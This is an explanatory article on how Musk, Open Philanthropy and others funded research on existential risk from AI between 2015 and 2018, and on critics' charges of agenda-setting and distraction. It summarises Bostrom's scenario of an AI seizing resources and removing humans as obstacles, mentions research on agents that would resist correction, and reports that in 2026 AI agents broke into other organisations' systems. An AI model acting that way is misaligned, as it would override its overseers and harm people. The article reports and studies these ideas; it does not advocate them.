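# Objections to billionaire funding of research on existential risk from AI, 2015–2018

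## What was funded between 2015 and 2018, and what was the quarrel about?

Between 2015 and 2018, a few people with technology fortunes began to pay for research on whether future AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million for this research in January 2015 and helped found the research company OpenAI that December. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had committed at least $40 million more by the end of 2017. Companies were spending thousands of times as much each year on AI in general, but nobody had ever spent much on this risk, so the new donors quickly became important to the few people working on it. Critics objected to the source of the money and its effect on the field, while defenders said hardly anyone else was offering to fund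 the work.

### The worry

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the worry widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, named for a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. He argued that AI might pass very quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, which could give the first such system a decisive advantage over everyone else. He also argued that high intelligence does not bring good values with it, so a brilliant system could have no goal except to calculate the digits of pi. Finally, he argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and remove whatever might stop it, and that humans are both a possible obstacle and a source of useful atoms. Together, these claims imply that building a very capable machine with a carelessly chosen goal could lead to human extinction.

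Open Philanthropy began as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and its early papers carry GiveWell's name. One of them, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which the managers of a factory give an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The AI pursues exactly the goal it was given, so the disaster results from a badly chosen goal rather than a misunderstanding.

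The same overview calls the argument "highly speculative" and lists several ways in which it could fail. Very capable AI might come first as narrow tools rather than as agents that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Progress from below human level to above it might be slow, as in chess, where programs took decades to go from the strength of a good tournament player to that of the world champion. Superior intelligence might also confer less power than Bostrom supposed. Open Philanthropy's staff nevertheless found most of the arguments against preparing unconvincing. They pointed to a survey, which Bostrom helped to run, where many researchers gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, though the staff had not vetted those judgements. They also thought that deliberate misuse of AI, for weapons or social control, might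 matter as much as loss of control, so at least one of the main donors was not worried only about Bostrom's scenario.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Between 2015 and 2018, "long-term AI safety" meant research on keeping AI under human control if it became far more capable than it was then. Much of the quarrel concerns the contrast between this research and work on present harms, meaning the damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance and unsafe automation. The contrast is useful but inexact, since the 2015 call for proposals funded by Musk invited work on privacy, autonomous weapons and unemployment as well as on the control of advanced systems.

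### Donors and recipients

Musk's $10 million went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and several others had started in 2014. FLI had just published an open letter, signed by many prominent AI researchers, that called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk said he donated because of that show of agreement, according to *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). Volunteers ran FLI in 2015, and it passed the money on to outside researchers through competitions.

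Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, both co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and donated to it. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists him and Open Philanthropy among its donors but does not state how much he gave.

Moskovitz and Tuna gave through Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organisation in June 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*. Its staff overlapped with the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Two of the movement's ideas recur throughout the dispute. Neglectedness is how little money and work a problem receives compared with its importance. The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Open Philanthropy considered the counterfactual effect of its first gift in the field, $1,186,000 to FLI's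 2015 competition. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) acknowledges that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere.

Two of the funded organisations were working on the problem before the book appeared. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, was created in 2005, according to Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy, somewhat removed from the machine learning that most AI researchers did. The new money led to the launch of a third group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, led it, and Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on these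 risks.

Unlike other recipients, OpenAI set out to build advanced AI as well as study its dangers. At its launch, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company and named Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its other backers included the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, but also two companies, Amazon Web Services and Infosys, so "billionaire funding" only roughly describes how OpenAI started.

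### What the money paid for

The first FLI competition funded a broad range of projects. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists projects on learning human preferences from observed behaviour, making AI systems explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and keeping weapons under "meaningful human control". One award went to MIRI for work on aligning superintelligent systems with human interests, and another helped set up a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy.

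The second competition, in 2018, focused on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten awards and their amounts. The smallest was $78,289, for a guide to utility functions (the numerical scores by which an agent ranks outcomes). The two largest were $276,000 each, for a programme on AI governance and a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. The awards total $2,000,036, which matches the announced total.

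Open Philanthropy mostly preferred to fund whole organisations. It gave Berkeley's new centre five years of support, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records three years of unrestricted funding for MIRI. Open Philanthropy's largest grant by far went to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected more benefit from the partnership, which included a seat on OpenAI's board, than from the work the money would fund.

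| Date | Donor | Recipient | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI, to pass on as research grants | $10 million | Siegel |
| July 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy, through FLI | 37 research teams | About $7 million | Kumar |
| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College and Berkeley) | £10 million | Oxford Martin School |
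| December 2015 | Musk, Altman, Thiel, Hoffman, Amazon Web Services and others | OpenAI | $1 billion pledged | OpenAI |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
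| July 2018 | Musk, through FLI | Ten research teams | $2 million | Conn |

Adding up the column would count some of the money twice, because both FLI competitions drew on Musk's original $10 million. He had capped his share of the first competition at $6 million, payable at $2 million a year. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015) confirms Open Philanthropy's contribution of $1,186,000. Together, these come to $7,186,000, which the announcement gave as "about $7 million". The 2018 round brought the amount awarded from Musk's gift to $8 million.

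The OpenAI figure needs more caution. Fortune (2015) reported that $1 billion had been "donated", but OpenAI's own announcement said that its funders had "committed" the sum and that the organization expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The figure was a promise, so it shouldn't be compared with the other rows as if it were cash.

The Leverhulme grant came from a traditional British charity endowed by a soap manufacturer, not from a technology fortune. It was worth £10 million, roughly $15 million at the time, which made it larger than Musk's gift of the same year. The grant does not answer the critics, since most of the other gifts did come from technology fortunes, but it shows that a donor didn't need a stake in the industry to find the subject worth funding.

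### How large was it?

How large the new gifts seem depends heavily on the comparison, but they were very large relative to the budgets of FHI and MIRI. In August 2015 GiveWell put those budgets at about $1 million a year each, based on FHI's budget for 2013 and MIRI's 2014 revenue of $1,237,557. Musk's first-round money alone, at $2 million a year, exceeded what the two institutes together had spent on AI safety in 2014. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI came to $1.25 million a year, or about 70% of MIRI's budget for 2016.

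*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts by the researcher Seb Farquhar, is the most careful count of the whole field in these years. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and tried to count money in the year researchers spent it. His totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called this a very loose guess. He assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their awards in 2016, which would make FLI's first round the source of about $2.7 million, or roughly 40%, of all spending on long-term AI safety that year.

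Government and company spending on AI was far larger. Tech.co's *The U.S. Government Wants to Supercharge A.I. Research and Development* puts the US government's unclassified research and development in AI-related technology at $1.1 billion in 2015, more than 300 times Farquhar's total for that year. McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimated investment in AI at between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, most of it internal research and development at large technology companies. DBTA's *The Artificial Intelligence Journey Has Only Begun*, which reports the same research, attributes $20–30 billion to the technology giants, with 90% of that going to research, development and deployment. Companies and investors therefore put between $4,000 and $6,000 into AI of all kinds for each dollar on Farquhar's list in 2016.

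These figures do not measure quite the same thing. The McKinsey estimate includes deploying products and buying start-ups. Farquhar left out near-term AI policy and ordinary computer science on checking and controlling software, some of which may well help to make advanced AI safer. He based his estimates for company laboratories on conversations and an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher. But these problems are too small to close the gap, since even if Farquhar had counted only 1% of the spending on long-term safety, the true total would still have been only about 2% of AI investment in 2016.

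Spending also grew faster than the amount of work done. Farquhar estimated that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing ten times as much work. The largest pledge in the table paid for very little safety research at first. Farquhar thought that OpenAI and Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016.

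Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined, according to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). That is consistent with the total of around $7.5 million given in October 2016 by Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

Researchers requested far more money than they received. About 300 applicants asked FLI for nearly $100 million in 2015, and 181 teams asked for $47 million in 2018, when FLI had $2 million to award. Funders therefore had a good deal of choice over what to fund.

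### The quarrel

Some people doubted that private donors should have that much freedom. President Obama, in remarks reported by Tech.co, said that if government did not help to finance AI, the values embedded in the technology might never be "properly debated". He was speaking of AI research in general, not Musk's grants. Other critics objected directly to the funding of safety research, though they published many of the sharpest criticisms only after 2018, when they knew things that donors could not have known in 2015.

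One objection was that donors set the research agenda by paying for some questions and not others, whether or not they influenced the answers. Another was that talk of extinction distracted the public and research funders from people AI systems were already harming. Some critics went further and argued that the fear itself reflected the outlook of a wealthy, technically minded class more than the evidence. The founding of OpenAI prompted a separate complaint that a handful of private backers would control a technology they themselves described as dangerous. Finally, critics charged that paying for safety research legitimized the industry and its leaders by making them appear trustworthy, and so less in need of outside control.

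Defenders of the funding argue that protection from a catastrophe is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. They say companies and governments were neglecting it, so without private donors there would probably have been very little research.

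## Did Musk's grants change what AI researchers worked on?

Musk's grants probably changed what a minority of recipients worked on. Some of the 37 teams that FLI funded in 2015 took up problems they would not otherwise have studied. Others would have done similar work anyway, and Open Philanthropy, the second donor, came to worry that some academics were relabelling research they had already begun. The most direct influence on a public funder came in 2023, when Open Philanthropy paid for part of a US government programme on AI safety.

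The charge of agenda-setting can hold even if donors pressure nobody. A grant programme's organisers decide which ideas are eligible when they write the call for proposals, and they choose who reviews the applications. Young researchers depend on grants for their salaries, so they have a reason to choose topics that will be funded. When well-known professors accept the money, the topic starts to look respectable to people who never applied. Government agencies, which have far more to spend, may then use similar language in their own calls.

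The research agenda came largely from researchers, and Musk, who did not draw it up himself, paid them and others to pursue it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought 79 people to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that produced a document of research priorities, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report*. FLI then based its grants on that document. The conditions on Musk's gift that GiveWell describes limited how much FLI could spend each year, not which projects it could choose. But private money also helped produce the agenda, since Jaan Tallinn paid for the whole conference.

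### The 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals accepted only research on making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gave priority to research that would keep AI safe "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Teams could study advanced future AI directly, or work on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be a first step towards solving a long-term one.

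Many researchers could apply because the grants allowed work on near-term problems. Those already working on proving software correct, or on getting programs to detect unfamiliar inputs, could reasonably argue that the same methods would help control more powerful systems. The wording gave researchers a reason to connect their work to the long-term problem without requiring them to leave their specialisms.

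FLI also tried to fund work that would "otherwise go unperformed". It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for company money or for the two big US government funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the military's research agency. This meant trying to change what researchers worked on, so critics and defenders agree about FLI's aim but disagree about whether private donors should pursue it.

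The call gave a rough plan for dividing the money: 50% for computer science, 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics, and 15% for education. FLI said it would adjust these shares based on the number and quality of applications.

Selection took two rounds. Most applicants had to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March 2015. A panel assembled by FLI then invited the more promising applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them and adjusted the budgets. Tegmark (2015) announced the 37 winning teams on 1 July in *And the winners are…*.

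The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 300 applicants, who requested $105 million in total, and 16 reviewers. About one applicant in eight won an award, and the awards totalled about 6% of the money requested. FLI kept its outside reviewers' names secret, as scientific funders usually do, but later described them as mostly professors, with some industry experts. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the reviewers as a group already favoured long-term work.

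Pressure to keep budgets small also affected the applications. Finalists heard that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and four of the awards came to between $98,400 and $100,000. GiveWell thought that this pressure, the length of the proposals and the modest sums on offer made applying less worthwhile. It suspected that the pressure had led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw, and that it might partly explain why few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. If so, it reduced the competition's influence on deep learning research.

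### Why the totals differ

FLI has published several totals for the 2015 round. The individual awards in its annual report add up to $6,704,830, which is consistent with the "about $7M" in Tegmark's announcement, but the same report says FLI awarded $7.1 million. That figure may describe the budget rather than the awards, since it is closer to the $7,186,000 that Musk and Open Philanthropy had made available. Musk's yearly limit could explain part of the gap between the budget and the awards, because a project lasting only one or two years would leave some of the later money unused.

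FLI's programme page gives a lower total of $6.5 million, without a breakdown. One possible explanation is that some projects ended early or received less in a later year, since FLI paid its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here. The shares below use the sum of the individual awards.

### What the 37 projects were about

The table sorts the awards by the main problem each team described in its public summary, whatever method it planned to use. A project counts under superintelligence if its main subject was AI at or beyond human level. Workshops count under their subject, so a meeting about employment counts under jobs. The summaries come from the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and the amounts from its annual report.

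| Main subject | Awards | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence and human-level AI | 9 | $2,375,730 | 35% |
| Robustness, verification and explanation | 9 | $1,560,394 | 23% |
| Value learning and machine ethics | 9 | $1,464,689 | 22% |
| Law, weapons and research ethics | 4 | $558,892 | 8% |
| Jobs, markets and the economy | 4 | $545,318 | 8% |
| Training | 2 | $199,807 | 3% |
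| All awards | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 99% because of rounding.)

Superintelligence received the most money, but mainly because of one award. Bostrom's centre for AI policy, run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge, received $1.5 million, which was 22% of the whole round and almost two-thirds of the money for superintelligence. Without that award, superintelligence would have received 17% of the remaining money. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that two of the smaller awards went to members of Bostrom's institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans. The three awards came to about $1.85 million, or 28% of the total. The school expected the centre's grant to make the institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI.

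The other projects on superintelligence were mostly small and theoretical. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to study an agent that rewrites its own program. Such an agent should accept a change only if it can show that the new version will act safely. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of proof above a certain strength can't prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could "prove" that any action was safe. The agent therefore has trouble showing that a successor that reasons the same way is safe. Kumar proposed to build software for testing some partial solutions. A $250,000 project at MIRI included work on agents that would not resist their programmers' attempts to correct their goals. Companies and government agencies probably wouldn't have paid for much of this in 2015.

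Work on robustness was closer to ordinary computer science and would have been useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Percy Liang of Stanford wanted systems to detect when the assumptions behind their predictions had failed, because most systems would keep making predictions however strange the input became. Andre Platzer of Carnegie Mellon proposed to extend a verification tool that engineers had already used to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

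Value learning means getting an AI system to work out from people's behaviour what they want. Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley, which received $342,727, dealt with the problem that people often fail to get what they want. Nobody has cured cancer, for example, but that doesn't show that people don't care about it. A very capable machine would need to take human limitations into account when interpreting what people do. Evans studied a similar problem in people who procrastinate or act on impulse.

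Several projects could go in more than one row. The summaries by Russell, Adrian Weller and Anna Salamon all mention AI that reasons better than humans. Weller proposed AI agents that police other agents, and Salamon offered training in reasoning to AI students. Michael Wooldridge's plan for a code of research ethics mentions superintelligence. Moving all four projects to the first row would raise it to 13 awards and 45% of the money. Counting value learning entirely as long-term AI safety would instead combine the first and third rows, for a total of 18 awards and 57% of the money. Kumar's project might count as verification, but it is too small to matter.

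The row for jobs is the most doubtful. Michael Wellman's project was about automated trading and financial crises, while David Parkes wanted to use economic theory to make AI systems with different owners behave well together. Only $145,318, about 2% of the total, went to the future of work itself, for a study of tax policy in an automated economy and a one-day summit in Washington. Wendell Wallach's $180,000 grant for workshops on controlling autonomous systems is listed under law and ethics but could have been listed under training.

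On any of these readings, a large part of the money went to subjects other than superintelligence. But none of the summaries was mainly about racial or gender bias, which matters for the argument about present harms.

The awards also differed from FLI's plan. Computer science received about 60% of the money if Parkes and Wellman count as computer scientists and 54% if they count as economists, more than the planned 50% either way. Policy and forecasting received about 26%, mostly through Bostrom's centre. Education and conferences received about 7%, less than half of what FLI had expected. Evidently both the wording of the call and the quality of the applications influenced the result, which is some evidence against the idea that FLI simply paid for a programme it had fixed in advance.

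### Careers and prestige

The two training awards were small, but they aimed most explicitly to change careers. Salamon planned a workshop for 45 promising AI students, and her organisation would then help them stay in touch with the problem. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford planned a summer programme for exceptionally gifted high-school students that would present AI safety as a possible career. FLI's other grants could pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and time away from teaching, and its selection criteria included the role a grant might play in a career.

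Most of the awards were too small to support a career for long. Excluding the one to Bostrom's centre, they averaged about $145,000, often spread over three years. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported that many of the three-year projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. A professor with several other grants would probably not have reorganised a laboratory around that amount.

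The recipients' prestige may have mattered more than the money. They included Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Manuela Veloso, a past president of the association; and Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference. Dietterich said his $200,000 grant would start work on "unknown unknowns", the parts of a situation that a system's designers did not anticipate. In February 2016 he gave his presidential address on making AI robust, and that summer he spoke at two White House workshops.

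Dietterich's statement is the kind of evidence that would support the charge of agenda-setting, because a leading researcher said that the money would launch a new line of work. However, he was already influential before the grant, and as a grant winner he had good reason to praise the programme. His support also helped the topic. Open Philanthropy listed an increase in the "perceived legitimacy" of AI safety research among the competition's benefits, and said that its main aim had been to help the field grow, which a critic could cite as an admission of agenda-setting.

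### The narrower round of 2018

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed the terms for its second competition, which opened in December 2017. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) argued that many new institutions and funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but that most worked on short-term problems. FLI therefore restricted the new round to artificial general intelligence. Applicants had to work on it directly or explain why their project was a necessary step towards making it safe. FLI expected to give about 70% of the money to technical research and 30% to everything else, including law, economics and education.

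The competition was also harder to win, with awards for about one team in 18 instead of one in eight.

The awards became narrower in 2018, though less than the call for proposals suggests. Five of the ten abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* are mainly about general AI or superintelligence, and those projects received 54% of the $2 million. Including a study of how to discourage competing developers from neglecting safety raises the share to 65%. The comparable share in 2015 was 35%. No 2018 grant went to work on autonomous weapons, legal liability or employment, all of which had featured in the 2015 round.

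The other four projects, with 35% of the money, dealt with techniques that didn't depend on general AI, such as teaching robots to cooperate with people they had never met. Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford received $250,000 to learn the preferences of different kinds of people. Her abstract uses self-driving cars and robot arms as examples and doesn't mention general AI. But in a statement Conn published with the awards, Sadigh said the work could help build algorithms for artificial general intelligence. The connection is reasonable, but it also shows how a narrower call for proposals can change the description of a project more than the project itself.

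In its guidance for the 2018 competition, FLI imagined an applicant asking whether to repackage a mainstream research programme as a proposal. FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would reject such proposals and stop funding any it had accepted by mistake.

Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford won awards in both rounds. Evans's second project tested an idea from Paul Christiano, who had received $50,000 in 2015 to study how a machine might act as a human overseer would have wanted. Christiano proposed letting a person use copies of an AI system as assistants to keep up with the next, more capable version. Evans planned to try this with humans in place of the AI, by breaking a hard problem into many small, mostly separate tasks. By 2018, the money was supporting research that built on the ideas of earlier winners, as one would expect in a field that was becoming established.

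### What Open Philanthropy found in 2017

Open Philanthropy published the most detailed assessment of the 2015 round in April 2017, about a year and a half after the projects began. It was judging its own grant, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. The assessment relies mainly on the impressions of Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. Neither had much reason to conclude that the money had been wasted, so their doubts deserve more weight than their praise.

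Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Those nine, about a quarter of the 37, are the best available estimate of how many projects happened because of the grants. The estimate is rough, because Dewey had not examined the projects in depth and said he had little confidence in these judgements.

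Open Philanthropy thought other awards had made less difference. It believed at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy would have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community that it considered "somewhat likely" to have pursued similar projects without the money. If these two groups do not overlap, as many as 14 awards may have changed little. This weakens the critics' case as well as the donors', because Musk can't have set the agenda of people who were going to study superintelligence in any case.

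The assessment repeats FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that the winners had organised or attended. The paper count looks too high, because the 43 publications listed on FLI's programme page include several working papers and technical reports. One report dates from 2013, two years before the competition.

Some of the listed papers clearly belong to long-term AI safety. One deals with agents that humans can safely interrupt, and another, from Russell's group, with a robot that must learn its human partner's goals while helping to achieve them. Others, on subjects such as hash functions for statistical inference and private algorithms for choosing among uncertain options, have titles that would fit any machine-learning conference. Ermon had proposed to work on reliable methods of statistical reasoning, so these papers may be just what he promised. But it is hard to tell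 from such a paper whether its authors would have written it without the grant.

By 2017, Open Philanthropy had also become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It did not say which projects had prompted the concern, because it avoided naming individual grants to protect reputations. If such relabelling was common, the competition changed how researchers described their work more than the work itself, and the donors had less influence and got less for their money than they had hoped.

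A cleaner test would compare the later research of the winners with that of applicants who narrowly missed out, since the two groups presumably had similar interests to begin with. GiveWell said it could not share the rejected proposals, so outsiders lack the list of rejected applicants they would need.

### Who had a say in the selection

Open Philanthropy said that a major reason it considered a grant was the hope that FLI would give a potential funder a larger part in the selection process. FLI did so, and Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for sending 11 proposals to the second round, and ten of them advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that those ten would not have advanced without his support. Four of them eventually received grants.

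Open Philanthropy's money also affected which projects were funded. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

Amodei, an adviser to one donor, therefore probably decided whether four projects, about a tenth of the total, reached the final round. He was an AI researcher whom any such panel might have wanted, and the other reviewers could reject his choices, and did at least four times. But he was on the panel because a donor was thinking of giving money, which is close to what critics mean when they say donors choose what researchers study.

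The people involved often knew each other. In 2015 GiveWell disclosed that Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who helped decide to give the grant. Five applicants had worked for or held positions at Bostrom's institute, where Beckstead had also worked. Two proposals came from MIRI, whose director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Two more came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee. One applicant was a friend of several staff and a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy.

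FLI had its own connections with the winners. Its annual report refers to "FLI's Stuart Russell", who received the largest award after Bostrom's. Russell was also one of the most distinguished AI researchers to take the long-term problem seriously, so almost any panel would have considered him a strong candidate.

Some overlap was hard to avoid in a field this small, and GiveWell deserves credit for publishing so much about it. GiveWell also thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either established academics or the existing AI safety community. But friends may share assumptions about which problems are important, and disclosing a friendship doesn't bring in people with different assumptions. The ties make it more plausible that one community's priorities had an advantage, though they don't show that anyone acted improperly.

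### Influence on public funders

If private grants changed government funding, their effect could be much larger than the sums in the table. In 2017, Open Philanthropy thought this might have started to happen. Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, had contacted Russell about a call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves, and Russell argued that it should include language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy understood that Munoz-Avila had approached Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, but did not know whether the grants competition had also contributed.

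Researchers had signed the open letter before Musk gave any money. If the letter prompted NSF's interest, the influence came from a public argument that many experts supported, and NSF might have become interested without the grants.

Open Philanthropy also suggested that a DARPA programme on "explainable" AI, meaning systems that can give reasons for their decisions, might be related to the publicity around the competition, but acknowledged that it had no specific information about a causal connection. DARPA had its own reasons for the programme, since such systems are useful to soldiers and doctors whatever happens with superintelligence. Both cases show little more than that the donors' ideas were circulating when officials wrote their calls for proposals.

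The evidence from 2023 is much firmer. In February of that year, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on AI systems that learn from data. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), names Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, alongside NSF. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers, and NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under the partnership. If the whole grant went into those awards, private money paid for a little under half of the total.

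A private donor was now paying for part of a government competition on a subject it had promoted for eight years. NSF (2023) listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviours that developers should prevent. That phrase exactly describes the paperclip factory in Bostrom's argument.

But NSF had not adopted a programme about superintelligence. The same passage covers prediction errors, system crashes and misplaced confidence when data are unfamiliar, and cites medicine, criminal justice and finance as fields where such failures would matter. NSF's stated aim was to design systems whose safety can be ensured with a high level of confidence. Most of this is closer to the robustness projects of 2015 than to the work of Bostrom's centre. By 2023 AI had also become far more capable and widely used, which gave NSF good reasons to care about safety without prompting from donors.

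### Later versions of the charge

Several of the best-known statements of the charge that donors were setting the research agenda date from this later period. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, argued in a 2022 *Wired* essay that wealthy supporters of effective altruism were promoting a harmful idea of AI safety. By then the movement's donors were spending much more than they had in 2015, and paying for student groups and prizes as well as research. Her argument fits those years better than it fits FLI's first competition, where more than half of the awards went to subjects with obvious uses in ordinary AI systems.

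In a 2024 study of the culture of AI safety research, published in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a community that sustained itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and whose members had spread into companies and government. This suggests that a donor can shape a field more by supporting the places where people meet and choose careers than by funding particular papers. But FLI spent only 3% of its 2015 awards on training, and much of what they described developed with other people's money after Musk's two rounds had ended.

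## Did the money draw attention away from harms already happening?

There is little evidence that grants for long-term AI safety took money away from work on present harms. Research on discrimination by AI systems lacked money in 2015, but the critics did not identify a donor who would have paid for it if Musk's cause had not existed. Whether the grants took attention away is less clear. In experiments, headlines about an AI catastrophe did not make the public less worried about present harms, but nobody can run the same experiment on a legislature or a foundation. The complaint that research on controlling advanced AI came far too early looks much weaker after the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

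Critics often complained about the money and the distraction together. In June 2016, the New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* by Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft's research arm. She wrote that warnings by people such as Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and called the hand-wringing a distraction from the sexism, racism and other discrimination in systems already in use.

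Crawford moved from money to attention in two sentences, but claims about each need different evidence. A grant diverts money only if someone would otherwise have spent it on addressing present harms, while a public warning can divert attention even if nobody spends money on it. Research can also be premature because nobody yet knows enough to do it well, even if it takes nothing from other work.

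### Was money diverted?

In December 2015, days after OpenAI's launch, Daniela Hernandez, a writer at the news site Fusion, argued that work on discrimination by software was not getting enough funding or attention. Her article, *What we need Elon Musk's billion-dollar AI non-profit to actually do* (Splinter), lists several cases. Google Photos had labelled photographs of African-Americans as gorillas, and a Google algorithm had shown women lower-paying jobs than it showed men. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had studied 120,000 names and found that searches for names popular among African-Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at a criminal record.

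She complained that donors were neglecting discrimination, but she did not claim that Musk had taken money from anyone or blame the shortage on fear of superintelligence. She thought Musk was right to worry about safety, and mentioned a worker killed by a robot in a Volkswagen plant. In her account, most research on the dangers of AI dealt with physical safety, such as Google's work on self-driving cars. Her complaint could be true even if long-term AI safety took no money from work on discrimination.

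Bart Selman, a Cornell AI researcher and FLI grant winner, had acknowledged to Hernandez earlier that year that FLI had not directly addressed racial profiling. He expected the subject to "fall under the broader umbrella" of making AI systems ethical, predictable and non-discriminatory. Indeed, none of the 37 funded projects was mainly about racial or gender bias.

Selman's umbrella was reasonable up to a point, because some methods serve both aims. Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, describe a good example in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (*Nature*, October 2016). Researchers had trained a system to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients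 to intensive care, and because that treatment worked, they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care. The system therefore rated them as low risk.

Doctors have a chance to notice a rule like that if the system can explain its predictions, and FLI's first competition funded research on such explanations. The same methods could help people check whether a far more capable system had learned something dangerous from its data.

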